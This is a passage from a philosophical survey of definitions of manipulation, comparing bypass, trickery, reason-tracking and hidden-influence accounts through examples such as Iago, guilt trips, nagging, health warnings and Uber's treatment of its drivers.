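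The wide definition of subversion may still be defensible, but it no longer identifies manipulation by how the influence works. James gave Jacques good arguments, and Jacques reflected on them calmly. Calling this subversion requires judging that Jacques ended up with a bad reason for what he did. That judgment is about the result of his reasoning, so an account built on it belongs with the trickery account. Gorin instead explains manipulation by the manipulator's failure to track reasons.

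### Dennett and his critics

Dennett (2012) took a view close to the strict reading in *Erasmus*, an essay for the award of the Erasmus Prize. Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, report his position that influence on a person's decision is not manipulative so long as it involves her rationality. Equivalently, manipulation never involves her rationality.

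*Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (2013), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes a passage that suggests why Dennett found this attractive. Replying to neuroscientists who say that everyone is already a puppet of the environment, he describes an "arms race between persuaders and their targets", in which folktales about innocents who fall for smooth talk teach children to be on their guard. Unlike a puppet, someone who is thinking can learn to spot a trick. But the innocents in the folktales are thinking too, and the smooth talkers still fool them. As it stands, Dennett's condition also implies that Iago and the candidate who quotes Scripture are not manipulating anyone.

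Kamphorst and Kalis call his account incomplete at best. They argue that many factors affect a rational decision without the person noticing, and that other people can adjust those factors and so influence which reasons she endorses. In another paper, *Why option generation matters for the design of autonomous e-coaching systems* (2014), they describe one such factor, pointing out that coaching software's suggestions influence which options people consider before they form any intention. A woman whose app suggests a run or a swim may compare the two without error but never consider taking the afternoon off.

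They conclude that an appeal to rationality alone cannot separate manipulation from mere influence. That seems right, but it doesn't settle where the line is. Any suggestion brings some options to mind and leaves out others, and most suggestions are harmless. If some manipulable factor always bears on people's reasoning, its presence can't be what makes an influence manipulative.

### Hostile to reason without going around it

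Despite these difficulties, Noggle finds something compelling in the idea that manipulation has a "hostile relationship with reason". But "bypass" is a poor description of that hostility. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) avoids the word, and its working definition is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This fits the candidate, who uses his voters' capacity to choose without respecting it. But it leaves open what respect requires, and people who disagree about graphic smoking warnings will also disagree about that.

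Massimo Renzo gives a more specific account, in which manipulators use their targets' rational faculties rather than bypass them, by "intentionally exploiting our capacity to exercise our practical agency". They do this to make their targets respond badly to reasons, so that the targets fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Iago fits this account well, since he could not have ruined Othello if Othello had been unable to draw inferences.

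Noggle worries that "reasons" can mean several things in accounts like Renzo's. By pretending to share the religious voters' faith, the candidate gave them one false premise and relied on them to reason correctly from it. They responded well to the reasons they had from their own point of view, given the evidence available to them. They responded badly only if their reasons depend on the facts, including the fact that he was pretending.

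## Manipulation as trickery into faulty mental states

Defenders of a trickery account think the candidate who quotes Scripture manipulates his voters because he gives them a false belief about his faith, even if they reason well from it.

Robert Noggle set out the best-known version in *Manipulative Actions*. He describes beliefs, desires and emotions as "psychological levers", each with an ideal setting, and holds that a person acts manipulatively when she tries to move someone else's levers away from those settings. Hardly anyone's levers are at their ideal settings to begin with, so strictly speaking she must be trying to move them further away.

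### A standard for each state

A belief should be true, so Noggle counts every lie as a manipulative act. But people can also mislead each other with truths, so he also needs a standard for attention. Someone making a decision should attend to all the true beliefs relevant to it, and to no others. Red herrings and floods of irrelevant detail break this standard. Leaving something out can break it too, as when a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money pays for overhead and large salaries.

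The standard for desires is that a person should most want to do what she herself believes she has most reason to do. Noggle's example is Satan's temptation of Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness. Satan reminds him that he is hungry and that he could turn the stones into bread. Both things are true, but Satan is trying to make him want to do something he believes he should not do.

An emotion can be faulty because it rests on a false belief or doesn't fit the situation. In one of Noggle's stories, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who secretly dislikes her, tries to make their friend Peter angry with her when only sadness or regret would fit. Emotions also direct attention, an idea Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, and they can direct it to the wrong thing. Jill worries that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family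 to visit for the holidays, he brings up her job so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her worry may be reasonable, but it isn't relevant to where they spend the holidays.

Iago makes Othello fall short of most of these standards. He gives Othello a false belief about Desdemona, much of it through insinuation, which leads Othello to fix on a misplaced handkerchief he would normally have ignored. Othello's jealousy would be fitting only if she had been unfaithful. He arguably still meets only the standard for desire, because by the end he believes he has good reason to kill her.

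The doctor who makes her patient feel guilty about leaving tells him nothing false, since she may really feel bad. But his guilt is unfitting, and it draws his attention to her feelings when he should be thinking about who would treat him best. If he stays while still believing that he ought to go, his desires are also faulty, because they don't match his belief about what he should do.

The account also handles the cases that were problems for the bypass account. Noggle imagines someone vividly describing the plight of starving children so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. This influence is non-rational, but it moves the listener toward the ideal, and Noggle calls it a kind of counseling. The smoking warning is innocent for the same reason, if the health agency is trying to make smokers about as afraid as it thinks they should be. If it chose pictures of a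 disease that it knew smoking doesn't cause, it would be manipulating them. Because the same tactic can be manipulative in one case and innocent in another, Noggle thinks that no list of inherently manipulative tactics could correctly distinguish manipulation from innocent influence.

### Bad reasons in disguise

Claudia Mills gave a narrower account in 1995. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that a manipulator tries to change someone's beliefs and desires by knowingly offering "bad reasons, disguised as good", or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. This fits Iago well, since he knows the handkerchief is poor evidence of adultery but presents it as strong evidence. It fits the doctor's sigh less neatly. She could be offering her unhappiness as if it were a good reason to stay, or simply making the patient too uncomfortable to leave.

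Noggle acknowledges a debt to Mills and thinks they nearly agree about the manipulation of beliefs. They disagree about cases like the second description of the doctor. Some manipulators work on desires or emotions without trying to persuade anyone, and Noggle suggests that they are so frustrating to deal with partly because they give their targets no argument to answer.

### Barnhill's clause about self-interest

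Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition keeps the idea of falling short of an ideal but adds a condition about self-interest. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest" or probably not in her self-interest on this occasion. Barnhill's wording requires the influence to succeed and mentions no aim, whereas Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt.

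Barnhill's clause about self-interest excludes cases in which falling short of the ideal does the target no harm. Suppose a coach exaggerates to a nervous runner how strong she has looked in training. She starts the race overconfident and runs better for it. The coach has given her a false belief, so Noggle would say he manipulated her. Barnhill can deny this, because a little overconfidence before a race is not typically bad for a runner. Barnhill can also deny that the husband who flatters his wife after a hard day is manipulating her.

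Barnhill can count some well-meaning people as manipulators because her definition covers influence that is "typically" not in the target's self-interest. If a man invents a story about a neighbor's lung cancer to scare his sister into giving up cigarettes, the result is good for her. He still counts as a manipulator, because false evidence about risks is typically not good for the person who receives it. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, reads Barnhill as requiring that manipulation hurt the target's self-interest, which is stronger than what she wrote.

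Even so, the clause probably excludes too much. For example, a woman might feel guilty because she has never repaid a loan from her brother, and her husband might use bad arguments to talk her out of her guilt so that the couple can keep the money. He would be leading her astray just as the doctor led her patient astray, yet she would end up richer and feel better. Barnhill could reply that losing a fitting sense of guilt is bad for a person, but then "self-interest" would include being a good person, and the clause would exclude much less than it seemed to.

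### The influencer's standard or the correct one

Noggle's account must specify whose ideals determine whether a mental state is faulty. A manipulator might be someone who tries to produce a state she considers faulty, or someone who produces a state that is faulty, whatever she thinks of it. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's own ideals, while Jason Hanna argues for the correct ones. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

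Suppose a zealot is convinced, falsely and without good evidence, that his town's new water tower is poisoning people. He goes door to door until half the town is afraid to drink the water. In the next town, a cynic who sells water filters runs advertisements in which a small child drinks from a tap while ominous music plays. The advertisements make no factual claims, and the cynic thinks the water is clean. In fact, an old pipe is leaching lead into it, so the fear she arouses happens to fit the danger.

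The cynic is manipulating people by the influencer's standard, because she is trying to cause a fear she believes is baseless. The zealot isn't, because he wants his neighbors to feel a fear he believes is fitting. By the correct standard, the zealot is manipulating people and the cynic isn't, because his neighbors end up with a baseless fear and her customers with a fitting one.

Noggle defends using the influencer's standard by comparing manipulation to lying. A person who asserts something she believes is false has lied even if it turns out to be true, and he thinks manipulation should work the same way. He also argues that people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. They know what they themselves think, even if they don't know what is true or fitting. Finally, he doubts that anyone could write down the correct standards, since reasonable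 people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance.

Defenders of the correct standard could still condemn the cynic by making the standard for belief stricter. Her customers believe, correctly but without evidence, that their water is dangerous. Noggle's 1996 standards require truth and relevance but not evidence. If they also required evidence, her customers' belief would fall short and she would again count as a manipulator. The zealot remains a problem for this view because he has made an honest mistake, like a stranger who gives wrong directions.

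Noggle accepts that the zealot is not a manipulator. In his own example, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively, though what he does may be worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to share his views. But Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that the validity of the influencer's beliefs about the target's ideal state must matter in an account like Noggle's.

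Noggle has to concede that a guilt trip isn't manipulative if the person using it is sincere. He says that children who sulk, and some adults, honestly believe that their wishes matter more than other people's, and that they are therefore not manipulating anyone. The same must go for the doctor if she sincerely thinks that patients owe her their loyalty. Her patient would feel the same guilt and make the same choice either way, but whether she had manipulated him would depend on whether she had an inflated view of what he owed her.

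However, a zealot who sincerely believes his conclusion can still be a manipulator by Noggle's standard. If the man with the water tower thinks his cause is too important for scruples and shows his neighbors photographs of children who fell ill from something else, he is manipulating them, because he is drawing their attention to evidence he knows is irrelevant.

In *Manipulation and Influence*, Dunstan (2023) describes a television preacher who warns that the end of the world is near and sells emergency rations, shelters and weapons on the same show. She has done this for ten years and is now quite wealthy. She may believe her warnings or disbelieve them, but she may also not care whether they are true, in which case she has no view about how frightened her viewers ought to be. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech made without regard for the truth "bullshit". Dunstan defends a trickery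 account but argues that its definition must expand to include manipulation by bullshit.

The preacher example also shows how hard Noggle's standard is for an observer to apply. To judge whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him furious, an observer has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have on him. Noggle admits that this is very difficult to find out. He concludes that it would be better to teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulative acts than to set up a system of blame or punishment. This gives regulators very little guidance, though it may be good advice for friends and families.

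### Pressure without a trick

The main objection to the trickery account is that nagging, charm and peer pressure do not seem to require a trick. A parent can give in to a nagging teenager without believing anything false or feeling anything unfitting.

Noggle tried to cover some of these cases in 1996. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese and sulks. She already knows what he prefers, so he isn't trying to inform her of anything. Noggle says Hansel is playing on her sympathy so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves, which is a fault in her attention.

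This works if Gretel comes to overrate Hansel's preference. But she might still believe that it is her turn and that her choice should win, and go to the Chinese restaurant only because she can't face an evening with a sulking man. Similarly, only some cases of peer pressure involve a mistake. In another of Dunstan's examples, Sarah is trying to cut down on alcohol, and her friend Percy keeps buying her drinks and calls her ungrateful when she refuses. He is trying to make her feel guilty when she has no reason to, which is a trick in Noggle's sense. Klenk describes a student named Taylor who hates drinking but lives in a hard-drinking fraternity house because it is cheap. He drinks because he feels he must to keep his room. If he is right, his housemates have not misled him.

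One could say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, without looking for something the two have in common. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as a conclusion to accept only reluctantly, because it doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things.

### Pressure as an invitation to weak-willed choice

In a 2025 book, Noggle replies with the mistake account, which counts both faulty mental states and weak-willed choices as mistakes. A weak-willed choice, or akrasia, is doing what one judges to be the worse option.

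The idea depends on the difference between a cost that makes giving in the better choice and one that leads someone to give in against their better judgment. Suppose the teenager's parent thinks a phone would be bad for the child's schoolwork and sleep. If the prospect of more nagging made buying the phone the better choice overall, buying it would not be a mistake. Noggle thinks manipulative pressure works differently. The parent judges that refusing would be better, even if it means a month of nagging, but gives in because they are tired and the relief would come tonight, while the harm to the child's schoolwork is months away. Cohen quotes Noggle as saying that such pressure can succeed only when the target "mistakenly chooses the lesser good".

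This has a precedent in Noggle's 1996 account, which already counted temptation as manipulation because it makes people want most what they believe they should not do. He now treats a nagged parent as someone tempted by peace and quiet rather than bread. Michael Cholbi made a related suggestion in 2014, that manipulators can wear down a person's resistance until she forms intentions that do not reflect her considered values.

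The account applies clearly to Gretel, who is weak-willed if she thinks she ought to insist on her turn. It is harder to apply to Taylor. If getting a cheap room really is worth drinking with his housemates, he has made no mistake, and Noggle would have to say either that nobody manipulated him or that they only tried to.

### Cohen's doubts

Cohen responds to an earlier statement of the same proposal by arguing that people can give in to manipulative pressure without making any mistake. In one of his cases, a couple are discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants. That partner asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The first partner seems to have manipulated the second, who wisely gives in after correctly judging that it is now better to go than to disappoint the children.

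A defender of the mistake account could say that the partner who called out changed the situation, not the other partner's mind, just as the man who wanted a psychiatric bed changed the psychiatrist's situation. Noggle set such cases aside in 1996. Cohen replies that this restriction conflicts with how people use the word "manipulation", and that Noggle has since discussed nudges, which also work by rearranging a situation. The objection is serious because the mistake account was supposed to explain everyday manipulation, and the camping trip is as clear an example of that as nagging is.

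In Cohen's next case, someone can't decide between two options, though everyone can see which is better by his own standards. A friend who is afraid he will miss his chance rushes him until he anxiously shouts out the right answer. Cohen says this is manipulation without a mistake. Noggle has a better reply here. If the friend made him more anxious than the situation warranted, she induced a faulty emotion, even though it led to the right choice. If his anxiety was proportionate to the danger of missing out, it isn't obvious that she manipulated him.

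Cohen also doubts that giving in to pressure is a mistake whenever the response is out of proportion to the pressure. He thinks a well-adjusted person lets others sway her to some extent, partly because they may see things she doesn't, even if they can't explain them at the time. Someone who calculated whether each concession was worth making would lack a social skill. If Cohen is right, Noggle can't identify mistakes just by comparing a person's choice with what she judged best beforehand. He would need an account of when it is reasonable to yield, and he would have to rely largely on that account to distinguish manipulation from ordinary social life.

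### Faults that the manipulator does not need

Cohen's doubts extend to manipulation without pressure. He describes a beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop. There the beggar asks the father for money in front of his children, when the father's hand is already in his pocket. The father would not have stopped in the street. He gives because he believes the needs of the needy come first and wants his children to see it. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him, although the father acted on his own values and none of his mental states was faulty. The beggar's timing is shrewd, but people are likely to be less sure that this is manipulation than they are about Iago.

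Klenk offers more cases of this kind. In one, a politician makes sexist comments to enrage the opposition, expecting their protests to put off undecided voters. The plan works. His opponents' anger is the fitting response to sexism, so he has not given them a faulty emotion, yet he seems to have manipulated them.

Klenk's deeper objection is that the trickery account treats a side effect of manipulation as its aim. A school cafeteria manager puts the salad where students are most likely to take it. Some may then choose it for the poor reason that it was in front of them. But the manager's aim is to get them to eat salad, not to make them choose badly. Klenk adds that a manager who did aim to make students reason badly would seem neither more nor less manipulative than this one.

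The objection applies even to Iago. He needs Othello to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful, but his plan would work just as well if the belief were true. Liars are usually in the same position. Someone who lies about the age of a used car wants the buyer to believe that it is three years old, and would be happy if it were. She is still lying, because she tries to produce a belief that she thinks is false. Noggle can answer the objection with a small change, by saying that a manipulator tries to produce a state that she thinks is faulty, whether or not the fault is useful to her.

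With this change, the account can count Iago as a manipulator, but it still cannot count the politician who provokes fitting anger, because his opponents' mental state is not faulty by his standard or anyone else's. Klenk concludes that the fault lies in manipulators choosing their means without caring whether those means reveal reasons to the people they influence.

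## Manipulation as influence that does not track reasons

If manipulators go wrong in how they choose their means, they can manipulate people who reason well, even by telling them only true things. Moti Gorin's account allows for this. In a 2018 definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls manipulation "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons" and adds that it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality.

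An influence tracks reasons if it depends on them. A woman tracks her brother's reasons if she recommends a film to him because he would enjoy it, and she would otherwise have kept quiet. Her cousin, who invested in the film and recommends it to everyone, is not tracking his reasons.

Gorin builds on Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators judge arguments by their effectiveness rather than their quality. Mills took this to mean that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one, though its being good is "merely incidental" to them.

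### A counterfactual test

Gorin's idea suggests a test, though this wording is a reconstruction. Influence is manipulative if the influencer would have used the same means even if the target had no good reason to comply. Green, the climate candidate, would have taken the same popular positions even if they had been mistaken, so she manipulated her voters. James, who wanted his cousin Jacques's money, would have argued for atheism whether or not Jacques had any good reason to die.

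The test gives the wrong result for the man who spends two months preparing his friend for a lie. He gives her only sound advice, because bad advice might put her off. Since he wouldn't give her advice she had no good reason to follow, the test doesn't count his advice as manipulative. But he would have given bad advice just as readily if it would have won her trust just as well. The test should therefore be what the influencer would do if the good reason were gone and the means still worked.

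The repaired test still conflicts with Gorin's view of one case. A patient's severe depression makes it hard for her to reach a decision that fits her own considered judgment. Her doctor helps her reach one by using the framing effect, people's tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on how someone presents them. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her, though he doesn't think this is even pro tanto wrong (wrong to some extent). Under the test, this isn't manipulation, because the doctor would not have used the framing if the patient had no good reason to choose that way.

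It seems better to apply the test to the influencer's choice than to the framing itself, which would push the patient toward an option whether or not the option was good. If that made the framing manipulative, the health agency that puts a gruesome picture on cigarette packs would also be manipulating smokers, since the picture would frighten people even if smoking were harmless. Applying the test to the influencer's choice does mean accepting the disagreement about the depressed patient.

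### Hanna's and Klenk's versions

Hanna (2015) suggests in *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences* that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". A sound argument can't be manipulative in this sense, and neither can a non-rational influence that leaves someone thinking as well as before.

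A 2021 paper by Klenk sets two conditions for manipulative action. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has to do so. He would have chosen the method even if it revealed none, whether or not he consciously thinks so. By Klenk's definition, a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognizes those reasons. Arguments can do this, and so can pictures and displays of emotion.

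Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, which makes it easy to classify the television preacher who may not care whether her warnings are true. Calling the account "carelessness" caused some confusion because the word suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care. Klenk now calls it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*.

Suppose a patient has a tooth that needs filling. Her dentist knows that she rarely says no to his receptionist, so he asks the receptionist to give her an appointment card with a date already on it. Nobody tells her what is wrong with the tooth. The dentist would never do this to someone with healthy teeth.

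- **Gorin's account,** on the reconstructed test, clears the dentist, because he used the card only because she needs the filling.
- **Klenk's account** makes him a manipulator, because the card reveals nothing about her tooth and he didn't mind that.
- **Hanna's account** makes the answer depend on what the card did to her thinking. If she would otherwise have asked to see the X-ray and weighed the options, it made her deliberation worse. If she would have been too frightened to think about the tooth at all, it probably didn't.

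Klenk thinks many well-meaning people are like this dentist. Parents and the designers of nudges often care whether someone has good reason to do something, but they pick whatever method gets the person to do it.

### Iago, the guilt trip, the nagging and the warning

All three accounts can count Iago as a manipulator. He would have planted the handkerchief whatever reasons Othello had, and the jealousy he provokes ruins Othello's judgment. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also imagines a version in which Desdemona has been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it. Gorin's account explains the complaint, because Iago would have done the same if she had been faithful.

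The doctor who sighs to make her patient feel guilty about leaving would presumably have done so however good his reasons were. But suppose she sincerely believes that he owes her his loyalty, and would otherwise have let him go. Her choice then depends on what she takes his reasons to be, and she seems not to count as manipulating him under Gorin's definition because it includes the word "deliberately". Noggle's account has the same difficulty, and Werner's objection to that account also applies to Gorin's.

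On Klenk's account, sincere influence can still be manipulative. In a case he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father named Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. Klenk counts this as manipulation, which is plausible after a weekend of repetition. But the first time Mike says it, he may be telling Janice something she should take into account.

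Gorin's and Klenk's accounts improve most on the trickery account in cases of nagging. A teenager who wants a phone will nag just as hard however strong the parent's reasons to refuse, and doesn't care whether the nagging reveals any reasons. Neither account requires the parent to make a mistake for this to count as manipulation. The same goes for Taylor, who drinks with his housemates to keep his cheap room. Hanna's definition fits these cases less well, because a parent under pressure may still deliberate well, but Hanna can say that nagging is another type of manipulation.

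The smoking warning is not manipulative by the counterfactual test, since a health agency would not use the pictures if smoking were harmless. Hanna can agree, at least if smokers tend to underrate the danger and the pictures correct this. For Klenk, the warning is not manipulative if the agency chose the pictures to help people grasp the danger, but it is if the agency tried out forty and kept whichever cut sales most, without caring whether smokers understood anything better. Both procedures could easily select the same picture, and many people will find it odd that only one of two identical packs is manipulative.

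### A salesman with sound arguments

Suppose a man sells heat pumps in a town where customers check every figure. He uses only sound arguments because he has learned that nothing else works there, but he would switch to flattery if it sold more pumps. A customer goes through his calculations, sees that a pump would pay for itself in nine years, and buys one.

Under Hanna's definition, the salesman is not a manipulator, because he used rational means and the customer deliberated well. Under the repaired test he is one, because he would make the same pitch to someone with no reason to buy if it worked. Klenk would agree, since one of his examples of manipulation is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting it.

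The verdict on the salesman is hard to accept, because the customer got accurate figures and can go on relying on them after she learns what he is like. Gorin's examples are more convincing, but in each one the influencer hides something the target would object to. The man with the journal is planning a lie, James wants an inheritance, and Green plays down the one policy she cares about. The heat pump customer, by contrast, knows that the salesman wants to make a sale. This suggests that some of the force of Gorin's examples comes from concealment, not indifference to reasons.

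Klenk distinguishes manipulative behavior from manipulated behavior, so he can reply that the salesman acts manipulatively even though nothing is wrong with how the customer came to buy the pump. That is probably right about the salesman, but it would give a regulator who wants to protect customers little reason to interfere with him.

A more technical difficulty arises when the only available means of influence reveal reasons. Klenk imagines trying to influence Mr. Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*, when only written proofs will move him. Because a proof always reveals reasons to Spock, it makes little sense to ask whether the influencer would have used one even if it didn't. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate Spock. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he therefore adds a second condition, that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, and counts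 anyone who violates either condition as a manipulator.

This doesn't seem to help, because a proof meets the second condition too. The condition also causes trouble when a teacher carefully picks a diagram to explain something but only confuses her pupils. Her method reveals no reasons, but she has not manipulated anyone. The 2021 definition avoids this problem because it mentions only disregard.

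The counterfactual approach makes evidence easier to find. Someone could learn what the salesman would do if sound arguments stopped selling by watching him in the next town, where nobody checks the figures. Klenk likewise suggests asking whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have chosen its "Mindful Moments" messages if the messages revealed no reasons for being mindful. If they would have, because the messages keep people using the app, the messages are manipulative. A company's internal records might well answer that question.

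### Which reasons count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists many kinds of reason, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones, and concludes that accounts like Gorin's are hard to evaluate until their defenders say which kind they mean. Which kind is meant makes no difference for Iago and the salesman, since neither cares about reasons of any kind, but it matters when an influencer cares about some of a person's reasons and ignores the rest.

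If moral reasons count, then on this account the interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find her bomb is not manipulating her. She has an overwhelming moral reason to tell him where it is, and he wouldn't play on her emotions if she lacked that reason. Yet this was supposed to be a clear case of justified manipulation.

It is worse to count only the reasons a person believes she has. Some smokers think smoking is safe, and the agency prints its warnings for them too. Honest persuasion often means showing people reasons they didn't know about.

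A third option counts the reasons a person has in light of the facts and her own ends. This gives the right result for the terrorist, who wants the bomb to go off, and for most smokers, who want to stay healthy. It also fits the case of Gorin's ninety-year-old patient. Her doctor expects her to die within six months and thinks the treatment should go to someone who will live to enjoy it. That may be a moral reason for her to give it up, but it has nothing to do with her own aim of getting every chance of better health. On this account, then, he manipulates her when he makes the treatment sound risky.

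This option gives the wrong result for Rick, the charity worker who points out Valerie's moral reasons to help people in need. If Valerie is entirely selfish, giving serves none of her ends, but Rick would make his appeal anyway. He would therefore count as a manipulator on this option, although his appeal is about as clear an example of rational persuasion as there is.

Klenk's account handles these cases better because it can count moral reasons and still distinguish Rick from the interrogator. Rick chooses his argument to show Valerie her moral reasons, whereas the interrogator isn't trying to show the terrorist any reasons. This is a good reason to prefer a test of whether the means reveals reasons over a test of whether the target has them.

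But Klenk's account faces a hard case too. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and Klenk stipulates that ample evidence favors doing so. Because of whom Bart trusts, however, he can only take in information that supports Donald Trump. So Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. This seems to be manipulation by Klenk's definition, since the appeal reveals none of the evidence to Bart, yet Klenk says he is unsure whether Kelly manipulated Bart. The doubt may arise partly because Kelly had no way to reveal the evidence, which makes it odd to blame him for not choosing one.

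### An advocate who would have argued either side

Suppose a barrister defending a man charged with burglary shows the jury that the only eyewitness was forty meters away and not wearing her glasses. The barrister would have prosecuted him just as ably if the other side had hired her first, so her decision to argue for acquittal doesn't depend on whether the jurors have good reason to acquit. If that makes her a manipulator, then almost everyone who argues for a living is one too.

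Defenders of Gorin's account can reply by applying the test to each argument the advocate makes, not to the side she takes. The question is then whether she would still have mentioned the glasses if they gave the jurors no reason to doubt the witness. An honest advocate would have dropped the point even if it would have persuaded the jury, while the heat pump salesman would have kept it.

Klenk replies that people don't have to care about the ends of those they influence. A marketer can put up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring what happens to everyone who reads it. Klenk argues that if influence were innocent only when the influencer cared whether the result was reasonable for the other person, only altruistic or mutually beneficial influence would qualify. On his account, it is enough that the marketer and the barrister choose their means of influence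 because it shows people their reasons.

But both replies weaken the standard. Suppose the police found the defendant's fingerprints all over the house. The missing glasses are still some reason to doubt the witness, but the jurors no longer have good enough reason to acquit. Similarly, a surgeon who told a patient only the true points in favor of an operation would be giving her real reasons, but few people would excuse him.

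They seem to differ in what their listeners can expect. Breakey, in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, counts withholding contrary evidence as manipulation only if the listener has "no compelling reason to expect" it. Jurors expect an advocate to withhold such evidence, and the prosecutor is there to tell them about the fingerprints. The patient has nobody to argue the other side. Breakey writes about speakers who believe their own conclusions, but the point seems to apply equally to a barrister who has no opinion.

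The political theorist Keith Dowding takes a stricter view of politics. His conditions for ideal persuasion in a deliberative democracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, rule out appealing to reasons the persuader doesn't accept. A candidate who argued like a barrister would break this rule. The rule makes more sense for candidates than for barristers, because voters are also choosing someone to make later decisions and need to know what that person thinks.

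### How much ordinary talk is careless

Klenk's account seems to count many ordinary acts as manipulation. A host puts on music so that her guests will relax, a husband flatters his wife after a hard day, and an applicant wears a good suit to an interview. None of them chose their means in order to reveal reasons to the people they hoped to influence. Klenk expects this objection and adds that much buying and selling will count as manipulation too.

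Klenk answers that manipulation is often harmless. Lovers may manipulate each other without doing anything wrong, and so may parents who want a small child to put her shoes on. An act either is manipulative or isn't, but on his view a manipulative act is wrong only to the extent that the situation calls for persuasion instead. He thinks this explains why parents should give children more reasons as they get older.

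This is consistent, but it leaves most of the difficulty to a theory of when people owe each other reasons. Someone who wants to know whether an advertiser has treated her badly would need that theory, and it would help her more than the definition of manipulation. Noggle made much the same objection to defending the bypass account by using "manipulation" as a neutral word.

Klenk can shorten the list of manipulators a little by pointing out that revealing reasons doesn't require making people deliberate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Klenk disagrees because people often have good reasons for unreflective feelings and behavior. A customer's smile can show a clerk that the customer is friendly, which is a reason to be friendly back, even if the clerk never thinks about it.

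The music and the flattery are harder to excuse in this way. Gorin's account handles them more easily, because the host wants her guests to enjoy themselves and the husband wants to cheer his wife up, and neither would bother if the guests or the wife had nothing to gain. Jones would have worn his cologne whether or not his date had any good reason to like him, so he is a manipulator on both accounts.

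## Manipulation as hidden influence

James, who wanted his cousin's money, and the man who spent two months preparing a lie both hid something their targets would have objected to. Defenders of a hidden-influence account think the hiding makes such influence manipulative.

### From Ware to online manipulation

Joel Rudinow remarked in 1978 that persuasion and coercion seem open, whereas manipulation seems more mysterious. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, turned this impression into a condition. A manipulates B only if B either doesn't know or doesn't understand how A affects B's choices. The second alternative is needed to cover Othello, who knows that Iago is talking to him about Desdemona but doesn't understand how this is affecting him.

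Ware wanted a definition of manipulation for a political reason. *Manipulating Manipulation* (Morriss, 1982) summarizes his argument that when governments and courts judge what is in someone's interests, liberals can let them override that person's wants only if manipulation produced those wants. Ware also required a specific manipulator who was morally and causally responsible for changing the wants, so wants that someone had simply picked up from their surroundings would not count as manipulated.

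*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) gives the best-known recent version of this account. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. A vulnerability may be a bias that nearly everyone has or something particular to her, such as a debt or a recent loss. Targeting means fitting the influence to her as an individual.

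*Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, a longer paper by the same three authors from the same year, says that hiddenness is the only one of these parts that is strictly necessary, and that the influencer must intend it. Exploiting a vulnerability is the usual way to exert hidden influence. Targeting makes the influence more effective, and therefore more worrying, but untargeted influence can still be manipulative.

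Susser and colleagues apply the definition to several ways the ride-hailing company Uber influenced its drivers. Uber showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand, which they call clearly manipulative. They doubt that it was manipulative to line up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended, because drivers could see what was happening even if they felt pressured. They have the same doubt about messages telling drivers who tried to log off that they were, for instance, $10 short of making $330. Those messages exploited people's preoccupation with goals, but did so openly. If Uber had secretly timed them for when a driver's bills came due, the messages would count as manipulative.

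### Why hiddenness threatens autonomy

Susser and colleagues compare two groups of friends. The first group puts fine martinis in front of someone who loves them but ought not to drink. The second group knows she worries about her weight and has heard she plans to spend the evening drinking, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles and stays sober. Susser and colleagues think only the second group manipulated her, even though she agrees that not drinking was the better choice.

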